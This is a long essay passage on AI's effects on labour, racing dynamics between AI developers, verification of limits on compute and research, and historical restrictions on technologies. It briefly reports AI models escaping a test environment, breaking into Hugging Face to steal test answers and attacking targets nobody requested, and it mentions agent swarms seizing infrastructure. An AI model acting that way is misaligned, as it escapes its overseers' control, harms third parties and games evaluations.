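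Politics may also have helped cause the pause. Some historians blame the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports and kept food expensive until 1846, although Allen suspects they were incidental. So the British record is good evidence that gains don't always reach everyone quickly, but much weaker evidence that political reform eventually delivered them.

### The same robots in two countries

A better test would vary the institutions and keep the technology the same. Studies of industrial robots come fairly close. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo compared local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007, predicting each area's exposure to robots from its mix of industries. They estimated that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%.

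In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues applied a similar method to Germany between 1994 and 2014. Robots displaced manufacturing work there too, but new jobs in services fully offset the loss. People already employed in the affected plants tended to keep their jobs and take on new tasks. The harm fell mainly on young people, because there were fewer openings for them.

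German institutions could explain the difference. Unions are strong in manufacturing, and employee-elected works councils have a legal right to a say in how firms reorganise work. But Germany also adopted robots more intensively, builds many of them itself and has a large export industry, and the two studies cover different years. Both studies also compare more exposed areas with less exposed ones, so they can miss benefits that reach the whole country, such as cheaper cars. The comparison shows that robots need not reduce total employment, but not how much of Germany's better result came from unions and law.

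### Early evidence from the labour market

The American labour share was falling long before chatbots, from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, according to the official series that Autor and Kausik cite. A further fall would not by itself show that AI was the cause, because globalisation, market concentration, weaker unions and an ageing population may also lower the share.

Comparisons between occupations are more informative, because they set jobs that AI can do against jobs it can't. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, at Stanford, found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs had fallen by 13%, relative to less exposed jobs, since chatbots came into wide use. We would expect such a decline if AI were replacing beginners, but exposed jobs may have other things in common. Many are in software, where firms had hired heavily during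 the pandemic.

We can't infer much from this about more capable systems. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei agreed that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet, but he predicted that it could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. His main reason challenges a central part of the task model. Farm workers who lost their jobs to machines could learn to run factory machines, but AI may be good at the new tasks as well as the old ones. He also expects developers to train away AI's remaining weaknesses within months, before people can build careers around them.

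Amodei wrote one of the best-known cases for optimism about AI, but he does not expect markets to share the gains by themselves. He thinks a problem this large will require government intervention, and he supports progressive taxation, possibly aimed at AI companies in particular. He sells the technology, so he has an interest in making it sound powerful, but this conclusion is less convenient for him.

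### What income leaves out

Handloom weavers had decided when to start work and how hard to work. Their families worked together at home and could talk or sing at the loom. In the factories, owners set the hours and watched the workers. Some weavers kept working at home for very low pay when factories paid more, which suggests that they valued their independence highly, although there were also too few factory jobs for them. Wages were rising steadily by the late 1830s, but living conditions in the crowded cities stayed bad until at least the 1850s. In parts of Manchester, 33 privies served 7,095 people. Higher wages did not give workers sewers, because building them took a public decision and public money.

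AI could again reduce workers' independence, even in offices that keep all their staff. Acemoglu and Johnson worry about software that lets managers control the working day minute by minute, and note that surveillance also weakens workers' bargaining position. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025) calls for clear rules on where and how employers may monitor staff, and on where AI may replace human decision-makers. Such rules would matter even if AI made everyone richer.

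Work may matter less to a good life than this suggests. Amodei thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships, and that people can enjoy a difficult project even if a machine could do it better. That is plausible for someone with a secure income and free time, but both depend on how a society distributes what the machines produce.

### Can anyone steer AI towards helping workers?

Acemoglu and Johnson want developers to aim for what they call machine usefulness. AI would give people better information for solving problems and making decisions, rather than imitate them, so that they could take on new tasks. Amodei sees a similar choice for businesses that buy AI, which can do the same work with fewer people or more work with the same number. He thinks an AI company can nudge its customers towards the second option, but that the market will produce both and that the nudge will mostly gain time.

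In the 1970s, Scandinavian unions and researchers began designing workplace computer systems together, starting from what skilled workers already did. Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Participatory AI* for reviving this approach. They admit that local groups can't realistically take part in training the largest models, which can cost over a billion dollars, so they focus on how people adapt those models to a school, farm or factory. In their history, they credit the early projects with reducing resistance to new technology but give no measurements of wages or jobs.

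The standard objection is that governments can't pick a technology's direction because officials know less than engineers, companies will lobby for subsidies, and nobody can predict which inventions will create new tasks. Barnett and colleagues also call the choice between tools and full automation a "false choice", because tools that need a worker will eventually lose to systems that don't.

Acemoglu, like Drago, answers with the example of renewable energy. He says it cost about 20 times as much as fossil fuel for generating electricity around 2000 and is now cheaper. But it is much harder for an official to check whether AI helps workers than to recognise a solar panel and check what its electricity costs. A hospital could use the same language model to let nurses handle more difficult cases or to employ fewer nurses. If a government subsidised "worker-friendly AI", companies would probably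 apply that label to a lot of software, whether or not it helped workers.

A tax on AI has a similar weakness. *Position* proposes taxing tokens, the small units of text that language models process. The tax could raise money to support people who lose their jobs, but it would apply to the tokens a nurse uses to look up a drug interaction as well as those a company uses to replace its call centre.

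The objection is weaker against policies that don't require officials to judge technologies. A government that taxes wages more heavily than machines already encourages automation, and it can change the rates without predicting what anyone will invent. It can also give employees a right to negotiate before new software changes their jobs, which leaves the judgement to people who know the work. Neither policy would save jobs that AI can do far better and more cheaply. They would have the most effect where a firm could profit either by automating the work or by keeping employees to do it.

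## Does competition make restriction impossible?

A government might have good reasons to restrict AI, and the legal power to do so, but hesitate because a rival would gain. This worry is the main objection to the premise that restrictions can hold. The argument has four steps:

1. Advanced AI gives a company or country an economic or military advantage.
2. Whoever holds back loses ground to rivals who don't.
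3. Rivals will not hold back.
4. So a restriction either collapses or merely transfers power to somebody else.

Allan Dafoe gave the general form of this argument, which he called military–economic adaptationism, in his 2015 defence of determinism. In his theory, states fight wars and companies compete for customers, and those that choose less effective technologies tend to lose or copy the winners. Over time, this competition pushes societies onto much the same path, even though people may argue about technologies and choose between them, and even if nobody planned the result. If Dafoe is right, societies should have the most freedom to choose where competition is weakest.

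If the United States alone paused AI development, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and want governments to halt the development of AI much smarter than people. They think even a joint American and Chinese pause would probably last only a couple of years before developers elsewhere caught up, unless the two countries enforced it globally.

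These estimates may exaggerate the loss, because followers depend partly on the leader. In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue that American restrictions would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to train their own on and less advanced algorithms to steal. This would make it harder for them to catch up, but a Chinese company that had drawn level could still overtake a paused American one through its own research.

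### Two games

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others do, is useful for examining the claim that rivals will not hold back. Suppose two rivals, A and B, can each either race or pace, which means developing AI slowly enough to make it safe. The payoffs below are illustrative, with A's listed first in each cell.

The first game is a stag hunt, in which everyone does best by cooperating but each cooperates only if confident that the others will:

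| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If A is sure that B will pace, A should pace too, because 4 is more than 3. If A is sure that B will race, A should race, because 2 is more than 0. Suppose A thinks B will pace with probability *p*. Pacing is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. So pacing is at least as good if *p* is 2/3 or more. If A puts the probability at 60%, A will race, even though both sides would prefer to pace together.

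The second game differs only in that a lone racer gets 5 instead of 3. This makes it a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Racing is now worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* for every probability *p*. A should race even if B is certain to pace. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2, when they could have had 4 if both had paced.

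In a stag hunt, competitors who expect their rivals not to hold back may not hold back either, which makes the expectation true. Trust can prevent this. In a prisoner's dilemma, trust doesn't help, and the payoffs have to change before competitors will hold back.

One such thing is a continuing relationship. Suppose A and B play the prisoner's dilemma every year, and once A races, B races every year after that. If A races in the first year, A gets 5 that year and 2 the next, a total of 7. If they both pace in both years, A gets 8, and A's advantage from pacing grows with every further year. Racing can therefore be a bad idea even with the second table's payoffs, as long as B notices quickly and neither side knows when the game will end. But the threat of later racing doesn't deter A if a one-year lead is enough to win permanently.

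### Which game are AI developers playing?

The answer depends on whether a developer would rather race ahead alone than slow down together with its rivals. That depends partly on how well it can control what it builds. If advanced AI is likely to escape its maker's control, a developer that races ahead might do worse than if it had slowed down with its rivals. This gives it a reason to slow down only if it would suffer the harm itself, so a company that expects the harm to fall on others may still prefer to race.

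How long a lead lasts also matters, because an advantage that a rival can erase in six months is worth much less than a permanent one. Many researchers expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. This could make racing more attractive by turning a short lead into a lasting one, but also more dangerous, because people might be unable to understand or control the result. The payoffs could therefore come to resemble those in either table.

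Finally, the payoffs depend on what leaders value. In September 2026, President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI, wins" (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). Someone who thinks this way probably prefers leading alone to mutual pacing. If even one player has the payoffs in the second table, cooperation fails for both, because a rival who would have preferred mutual pacing now expects a race and does better by joining it.

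### What AI companies said in 2026

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He thought the method for building powerful AI was too simple to suppress. He also thought authoritarian countries would keep going even if every company in the democracies slowed down, and he saw no way to enforce an agreement with them.

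In July, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance methods for controlling the speed of automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

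More than 1,200 people had signed the letter by the next day, and the total later reached 1,386. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). By a rough count in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, as had 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Senior people at rival companies clearly shared the worry, but most of their colleagues had not signed. The same post quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who thought the letter's wording played down the danger and that "security measures" would do little against self-improving machines.

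Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as the second table does. The signatures fit either game, though, because in both games the two sides do better if both pace than if both race. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would gladly sign up to a rule that bound everyone, and would then try to get around it.

Amodei went further on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities, though they need not stop training them. He proposed three steps:

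- Outside evaluators work inside each company, with access like an employee's, and check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law requires it.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

He committed Anthropic to the first step but did not offer to slow down alone. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on the essay, repeats Anthropic's earlier statement that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed within hours that "we need to pace the frontier" and made the same promise about evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, replied, "Dario is right."

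Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. AI had begun to speed up AI research considerably, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and, by his own guess, do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He changed his mind because he had come to think that racing was more dangerous, not because he had found a new way to make China comply. In November, he still called a stop or pause infeasible and undesirable (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

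Amodei also had a commercial interest in a slowdown. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when he, as its chief executive, asked everyone to go more slowly. A leader can gain from a slowdown that keeps the companies in their current order, so Amodei's support is weaker evidence of a stag hunt than support from a company in third place would be. Altman and Musk were behind and had less to gain this way, but agreeing in public required little of them.

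### Why companies can't simply agree

Six days after Amodei's essay, four paying chatbot users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, seeking to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They alleged that the companies had agreed to develop AI more slowly than competition would require, which would make subscriptions worth less (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

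According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs did not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down, or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Amodei had already written in his essay that some kinds of coordination would need government support. Whatever the merits of the suit, antitrust law makes it risky for companies to coordinate on their own. It generally exists to stop competitors from making deals that leave customers worse off, and a judge may find it hard to tell a safety agreement from a cartel.

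A government can enforce restraint that the companies can't enforce on each other, at least within its own borders. Suppose that A and B are American companies in a prisoner's dilemma, and a law imposes a penalty worth 3 points on any company that races. A lone racer now gets 2 instead of 5, and if both race they each get −1. Pacing becomes the better choice whatever the other company does. Each company has to expect that the government will catch and punish companies that race, but it doesn't have to trust the other company.

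The US government has not passed such a law. On 29 September the White House and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence" that covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Such promises may help companies trust one another, but without a penalty for breaking them, the companies' incentives stay the same.

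Countries have no government above them that could impose the penalty. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore, a Yale political scientist, and Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, describe a race between companies inside a race between countries. They write that American companies and officials mostly oppose binding rules by arguing that China will win if the United States slows down. An agreement between the two countries would remove this excuse.

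Landemore and Tang think that both races are stag hunts. The stag is a frontier that moves slowly enough to be safe, and the hare is the lead that one company or country can take by running ahead. They say that nobody prefers the hare and that a hunter settles for it only after losing faith in the others, so rivals need assurance more than coercion. This hopeful reading assumes that every important player would prefer a shared slowdown to a lead of its own. That is the point in dispute, and Trump's remark suggests that at least one player may not.

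### What assurance would require

Rivals who want to pace AI development need to see whether the others are doing so. Chips make this easier to check, because frontier models need thousands of expensive, specialised ones from a small number of manufacturers, and inspectors can count them much more easily than they can track ideas.

Scher and colleagues have drafted an agreement on this basis, in which the United States and China would lead a coalition of states that would ban any training run using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Any set of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept at a monitored site. Governments would search for existing chips using supply records, electricity consumption, intelligence and whistleblowers,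 and inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. The limits are strict enough to rule out training a model like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about four times as much computation as the ban would allow.

A limit on chips would not be enough, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same hardware. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), Scher lists 28 ways to check whether people are obeying limits on research, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with scientists, auditors who work full-time at AI companies and automated code reviews. Some are not ready to use. He also cites an estimate that developers used fewer than eight H100s to come up with about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size, and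 the draft agreement would let anyone own twice as many chips without monitoring.

However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger models, so a secret project would eventually need more chips and become easier to detect. Detection is also easier because few people, perhaps tens of thousands, can advance the frontier. But this advantage may not last, because AI systems are taking over more of the research, and they are easier to copy and hide than scientists. Inspection also takes political courage. Members of the treaty against chemical weapons can demand an inspection of any site at short notice, but Scher notes that none has ever done so.

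Verification does not have to be perfect to be useful. In the stag hunt above, pacing is A's better choice if A is more than two-thirds confident that B is pacing too. The required confidence rises with the value of a lone lead, and would be 80% if a lone racer got 3.5 instead of 3. Verification might therefore be good enough even if it missed a secret laboratory that could make only minor improvements, but it would have to detect one that could win outright.

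Rivals also need an observer they all trust. Evaluators with the same access as employees could see a great deal, but Landemore and Tang object that the companies hire them and set the risk thresholds they apply. A competitor might doubt their independence, and the Chinese government would have even more reason to. Landemore and Tang's solution involves a global citizens' assembly. MIRI's draft would instead support separate American and Chinese efforts to verify compliance, so that neither government would have to rely entirely on someone else's word. This seems more realistic for two governments that distrust each other, though it would give each a close view of the other's industry. So far the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could be used to warn a rival of an accident but not to check how fast anyone was developing AI.

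Pacing is harder to verify than a halt, because inspectors have to judge how fast a company is moving instead of whether it is moving at all. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (November 2026), Leicht complained that no one knew what pacing meant or how to put it into practice.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), published the same day, offers one of the more concrete answers. It proposes that companies disclose how they divide their computing power, have independent auditors check the figures, and then devote a smaller share to research on making models more capable. In its example, a company uses 64% for this research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping the share at 15% from January 2027 would delay runaway self-improvement by a year, which they consider too short to make it safe. The year would be useful mainly for negotiating a more durable agreement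 while chips are still scarce enough to count.

### Restrictions that don't depend on rivals

Competition matters far more for some uses of AI than for others, depending on what a country would lose if it restricted a use and its rivals did not. A country that gave up AI in its armed forces might lose a war. One that stopped frontier research might fall behind in every field that relies on the best models, including weapons and cyberattack. In both cases, competition is a strong argument against unilateral restriction, and an agreement with rivals would be very valuable.

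Policing is very different. If France forbade its police to identify people in a crowd by their faces, the police might catch fewer criminals, but China would gain nothing from this. The French would live with both the missed arrests and the added privacy, so they could weigh one against the other without knowing what any other country planned to do. The same is true of a rule that keeps chatbots out of primary schools. If chatbots turned out to be excellent teachers, a country with this rule might have a less skilled workforce in twenty years, but it would have plenty of time to notice and change the rule.

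Hiring is slightly more exposed to foreign competition. A ban on software that rejects job applicants would apply to every employer in the country, so none would gain an advantage over domestic competitors. Exporters might pay a little more to recruit people than their foreign rivals do, but countries already accept larger costs when they set minimum wages and safety standards.

Office automation lies in the middle. An insurer that had to keep all its claims clerks could lose customers to a foreign company that replaced its clerks with AI. A government could reduce this problem by applying the same rule to every company that sells insurance in the country, but that wouldn't protect its insurers' sales abroad. The more an industry depends on exports, the more a country would need its trading partners to adopt similar rules.

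The categories overlap, since an army can use software developed for the police, and sales to schools and employers help pay for research. But a restriction on use leaves developers free to build the same model and sell it for other purposes, so it usually has little effect on a country's position in the race. Rules on policing, schools and hiring may still fail because companies lobby against them or officials don't enforce them, but solving those problems doesn't require a treaty with China.

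## What happened when societies restricted earlier technologies

People have restricted dangerous or unpopular technologies many times before AI. How well this worked depends on what counts as success. Restraint, the outcome in which a technology that people could have built or used goes unbuilt or unused, takes four main forms:

- Delay: the technology arrives later than it would have.
- Limits on use: people have the technology but may use it only for some purposes or under some conditions.
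- Abandonment: a country or company starts on a technology and then gives it up.
- Lasting prevention: nobody builds or uses the technology for decades, although somebody could.

The classification of a case can change over time, because a ban that looks permanent after twenty years may be lifted after forty, which would make it a delay.

### Recombinant DNA: a pause of months

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. Some feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus could escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments, and as far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

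In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most gene-splicing research, with stricter safety measures for more dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, turned the agreement into rules for its grant holders in 1976. It relaxed the rules a few years later, when no harm had appeared. American regulators approved insulin made by genetically modified bacteria in 1982.

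Scientists played the decisive role in restricting recombinant DNA research, and the public got involved late. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of these experiments at Harvard and MIT and asked a board of residents without expertise in the field to review them. The board recommended allowing them with extra safeguards.

The Asilomar pause was easy because nobody had a product to sell yet, the researchers mostly knew one another, and they expected to start again soon. AI developers had none of these advantages by 2026. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can organise a short delay at an early stage, but the researchers involved never tried to stop the technology permanently.

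### Leaded petrol and CFCs

Governments restricted leaded petrol about fifty years late. Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. The next year, five workers at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning. The manufacturer suspended sales in 1925 while a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General investigated. After a few months, the committee found no good grounds for a ban, though it called for further study. Sales resumed in 1926, and for the next forty years industry-funded scientists did most of the research on whether lead was safe.

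In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that industry had raised the amount of lead in people's bodies far above natural levels. In 1973 American officials began ordering refiners to reduce the lead in petrol, both to protect health and because lead ruins catalytic converters, which carmakers needed to meet new pollution limits. The average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than three-quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990. A ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles took effect in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

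Officials were decisive in restricting leaded gasoline, and they relied on scientists whose work the lead industry had fought. The rules have lasted because drivers lost almost nothing by them. But they were of limited help to people who had grown up before them, and the delay did the most harm.

Governments acted faster on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Environmental groups publicised the warning, many Americans stopped buying sprays that contained CFCs, and the US government banned most such sprays in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required them only to halve their use of the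 main CFCs. Later amendments ended production for nearly all purposes in rich countries by 1996 and in developing countries by 2010.

American officials expected the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals to bring their country about $3.5 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of about $21 billion. Because the expected benefits were so much larger than the cost, the United States could join without much trust in its rivals. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer members pay for the change. DuPont, the largest producer, had resisted early controls but supported international limits from 1986, when it could hope to sell replacement chemicals.

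Scientists found the problem, consumers and campaigners made it a political issue, officials negotiated the treaty, and industry stopped resisting. The ban on CFCs has held for three decades with one serious breach, when factories in eastern China began making one of them again after 2012. Scientists detected the gas in the atmosphere and emissions fell, but secretly training an AI model leaves no such trace.

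### Nuclear power: opposite choices by neighbours

France and Italy both depended on imported oil when prices soared in 1973. France responded with the Messmer Plan, a huge reactor-building programme, and now gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power. Italy built four plants, then held a referendum in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster. According to the nuclear case study in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), the anti-nuclear side won 70–80% of the vote on each of three technical questions, and all four plants had closed by 1990. A later government tried to bring reactors back, but 94% of voters rejected its plan in 2011, shortly after the Fukushima accident.

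Italy and France had access to the same technology, and each could have done what the other did, so they are a good example of a political choice that mattered. The public was decisive in Italy but had almost no influence in France, where the government announced its plan without a public or parliamentary debate. Those who want citizens to decide about technology should find this slightly uncomfortable, because the French choice has probably saved more lives. Coal and gas cause far more deaths through air pollution than reactors do through accidents.

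Italy's government put the total cost of leaving nuclear power at over €50 billion, which AI Impacts converts to about €1.8 billion a year, but that government wanted to build reactors and so had a reason to choose a high figure. The restriction held for 39 years and is now weakening. On 23 September 2026 the Senate voted 81 to 51 for a law that creates a framework for new reactors but does not authorise any construction (ABC News, *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy*, 2026). One poll in June found that about 55% of Italians favoured new kinds of plant, with the most support among people too young to remember Chernobyl.

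Fear of a disaster seems to fade over a generation or so, while the practical reasons for a technology remain. War has added to those reasons by making imported fuel less secure. Coda Story reports that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, has called Europe's turn away from nuclear power a "strategic mistake". The Swiss may also get a chance to reconsider, because opponents of a law that would allow new nuclear plants gathered 78,922 valid signatures to force a referendum, according to Corriere del Ticino's *Legge federale sull’energia nucleare, referendum riuscito* (2026). Their coalition, which includes the Greens and Social Democrats, argues that new plants would cost billions and hold back renewable energy, according to Corriere del Ticino's *Al via la campagna referendaria contro il ritorno al nucleare* (2026).

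The United States never banned nuclear power, but its regulators made new plants extremely expensive. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much, partly because the rules kept changing during construction. Between 1978 and 2013, nobody in the country began a reactor that was later finished. AI Impacts isn't sure whether activists planned this or regulators had no reason to care if anyone built plants. The rules were not the only cause, since electricity demand also grew more slowly after 1973 and borrowing became more expensive.

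AI Impacts estimates that if nuclear reactors replaced coal in supplying a fifth of American electricity, about 800 billion kilowatt-hours a year, they would save $16 billion and prevent roughly 20,000 deaths annually. The savings assume that nuclear power would be 2 cents cheaper per kilowatt-hour. Coal causes about 25 deaths per billion kilowatt-hours, compared with 0.03 for nuclear power. If the reactors replaced natural gas instead, they would prevent only about 2,000 deaths a year and save hardly any money. The 2-cent difference also assumes that sensible rules would make American reactors far cheaper, which nobody has tested.

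After Fukushima, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government decided to close all of Germany's nuclear plants, though it had earlier extended their lives. Protesters and the Green Party had worked towards a shutdown for decades. The last plant shut in April 2023. AI Impacts cites economists' estimate that closing about half of the plants added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs, $1.8 billion in climate damage and 1,100 deaths, against a gain of $0.2 billion from less waste and a lower risk of accidents. So a rich industrial country was willing to abandon a useful technology at great expense.

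### Weapons that governments gave up

Governments have started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, whereas President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s.

Countries that gave up nuclear weapons, or their efforts to build them, did so for different reasons. Sweden worked on a bomb from the 1940s and could probably have built one, but by 1968 it had given up. It needed the money for the welfare state, a small arsenal might have drawn it into a war, and a peace movement had helped turn voters and the ruling Social Democrats against the bomb. South Africa's leaders secretly built six bombs, then dismantled them around 1990, as the Cold War ended and white rule was collapsing. South Korea and Taiwan stopped largely because of pressure from the United States, which protected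 both. Officials and political leaders usually decided the outcome, though the public also mattered in Sweden.

The attempt to prevent nuclear weapons altogether failed. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear activities. One of the 43 works reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) argues that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The same work argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both preferred to keep the bomb from spreading. The treaty has slowed the spread considerably, though North Korea joined it, left and tested a bomb in 2006.

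An international ban on biological weapons did not stop the Soviet Union from developing them. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, partly because his advisers thought such weapons added little for a country with nuclear ones. The Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids countries to develop or keep them, took effect in 1975 with the Soviet Union among its founders. But the Soviet government had already begun expanding its own programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many in institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit to the programme until 1992.

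The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and a laboratory that grows germs for weapons can look much like one that makes vaccines. Officials in Washington gave up their biological weapons, but officials in Moscow kept theirs for at least seventeen years after the treaty took effect. The treaty helped make these weapons shameful, and no government now admits to wanting them. The shame probably discourages some countries, but it doesn't help anyone find out how many are cheating.

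### Human cloning and solar geoengineering

Examples of lasting prevention are the hardest to find, and human reproductive cloning is probably the best one. In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. President Clinton barred federal money for human cloning within weeks, dozens of countries later outlawed it, and in 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration against it by 84 votes to 34. The declaration is not binding, and the United States still has no federal law against privately funded human cloning. Yet nobody is known to have cloned a person in the almost thirty years since Dolly, even though Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018.

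Scientists, officials and the public all opposed human cloning, so it is hard to say whose opposition mattered most. Societies also lost almost nothing by giving it up. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, most infertile couples have other ways to have a child, and armies and companies would gain little because a clone would take twenty years to grow up. Barnett and colleagues set cloning aside for roughly that reason. Editing the genes of embryos is slightly more tempting, and the taboo against it has already failed once. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison.

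Solar geoengineering means cooling the earth by reflecting sunlight, usually by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. No country has tried it, although AI Impacts' companion study of this case, also called *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), estimates that it would cost $1–10 billion a year and bring the world benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century.

Scientists were again the main obstacle to solar geoengineering. Before 2006 they published only one or two papers a year on it, because many thought that even discussing it would weaken the case for cutting emissions. Then Paul Crutzen, who had won a Nobel prize for his work on ozone, wrote in favour of researching it, and by 2009 scientists were publishing more than 50 papers a year. Outdoor experiments remained very difficult. British researchers cancelled one in 2012 after protests and a dispute over a patent.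 In 2021 a Harvard team postponed a balloon flight in Sweden that would have released no particles, after objections from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an indigenous people. Harvard ended the project in 2024.

AI Impacts points out that large countries won't use solar geoengineering because nobody has shown it to be safe, and nobody can show that because opponents block the experiments. But it is too early to call this a successful refusal. The particles would cool the planet within months or years, so a government loses little by waiting until warming gets worse before using them.

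The taboo is now much weaker. In October 2026, more than 250 people met in Reykjavik for a three-day summit on deliberate climate intervention (Heatmap News, *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland*, 2026). Stardust, a start-up that hopes to sell reflective particles to governments, has raised $75 million (Young, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*, 2026). Lazard's *Planetary Power* (2026) warns that states and companies increasingly seem to want these technologies for strategic advantage.

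Meanwhile, some American politicians want legal bans. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research*, Megan Husted counts 70 bills in 29 states in the latest legislative session, many of them influenced by the false belief that aircraft are already spraying chemicals on people. Only one passed. Tennessee, Louisiana and Florida have bans, but she notes that nobody in Florida was doing what the state banned. Full compliance there would not show that the ban had prevented anything.

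### How much did anyone give up?

A restriction is better evidence that societies can control technology if people wanted the thing being restricted. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* therefore looks for cases in which somebody could have expected substantial value from a technology but held back because of harm that would not directly affect them. AI Impacts researcher Jeffrey Heninger has studied three cases in detail. The figures below come from AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, which gives them only to the nearest power of ten.

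| Technology | Estimated value forgone | Main reason for restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Solar geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups oppose the necessary experiments |
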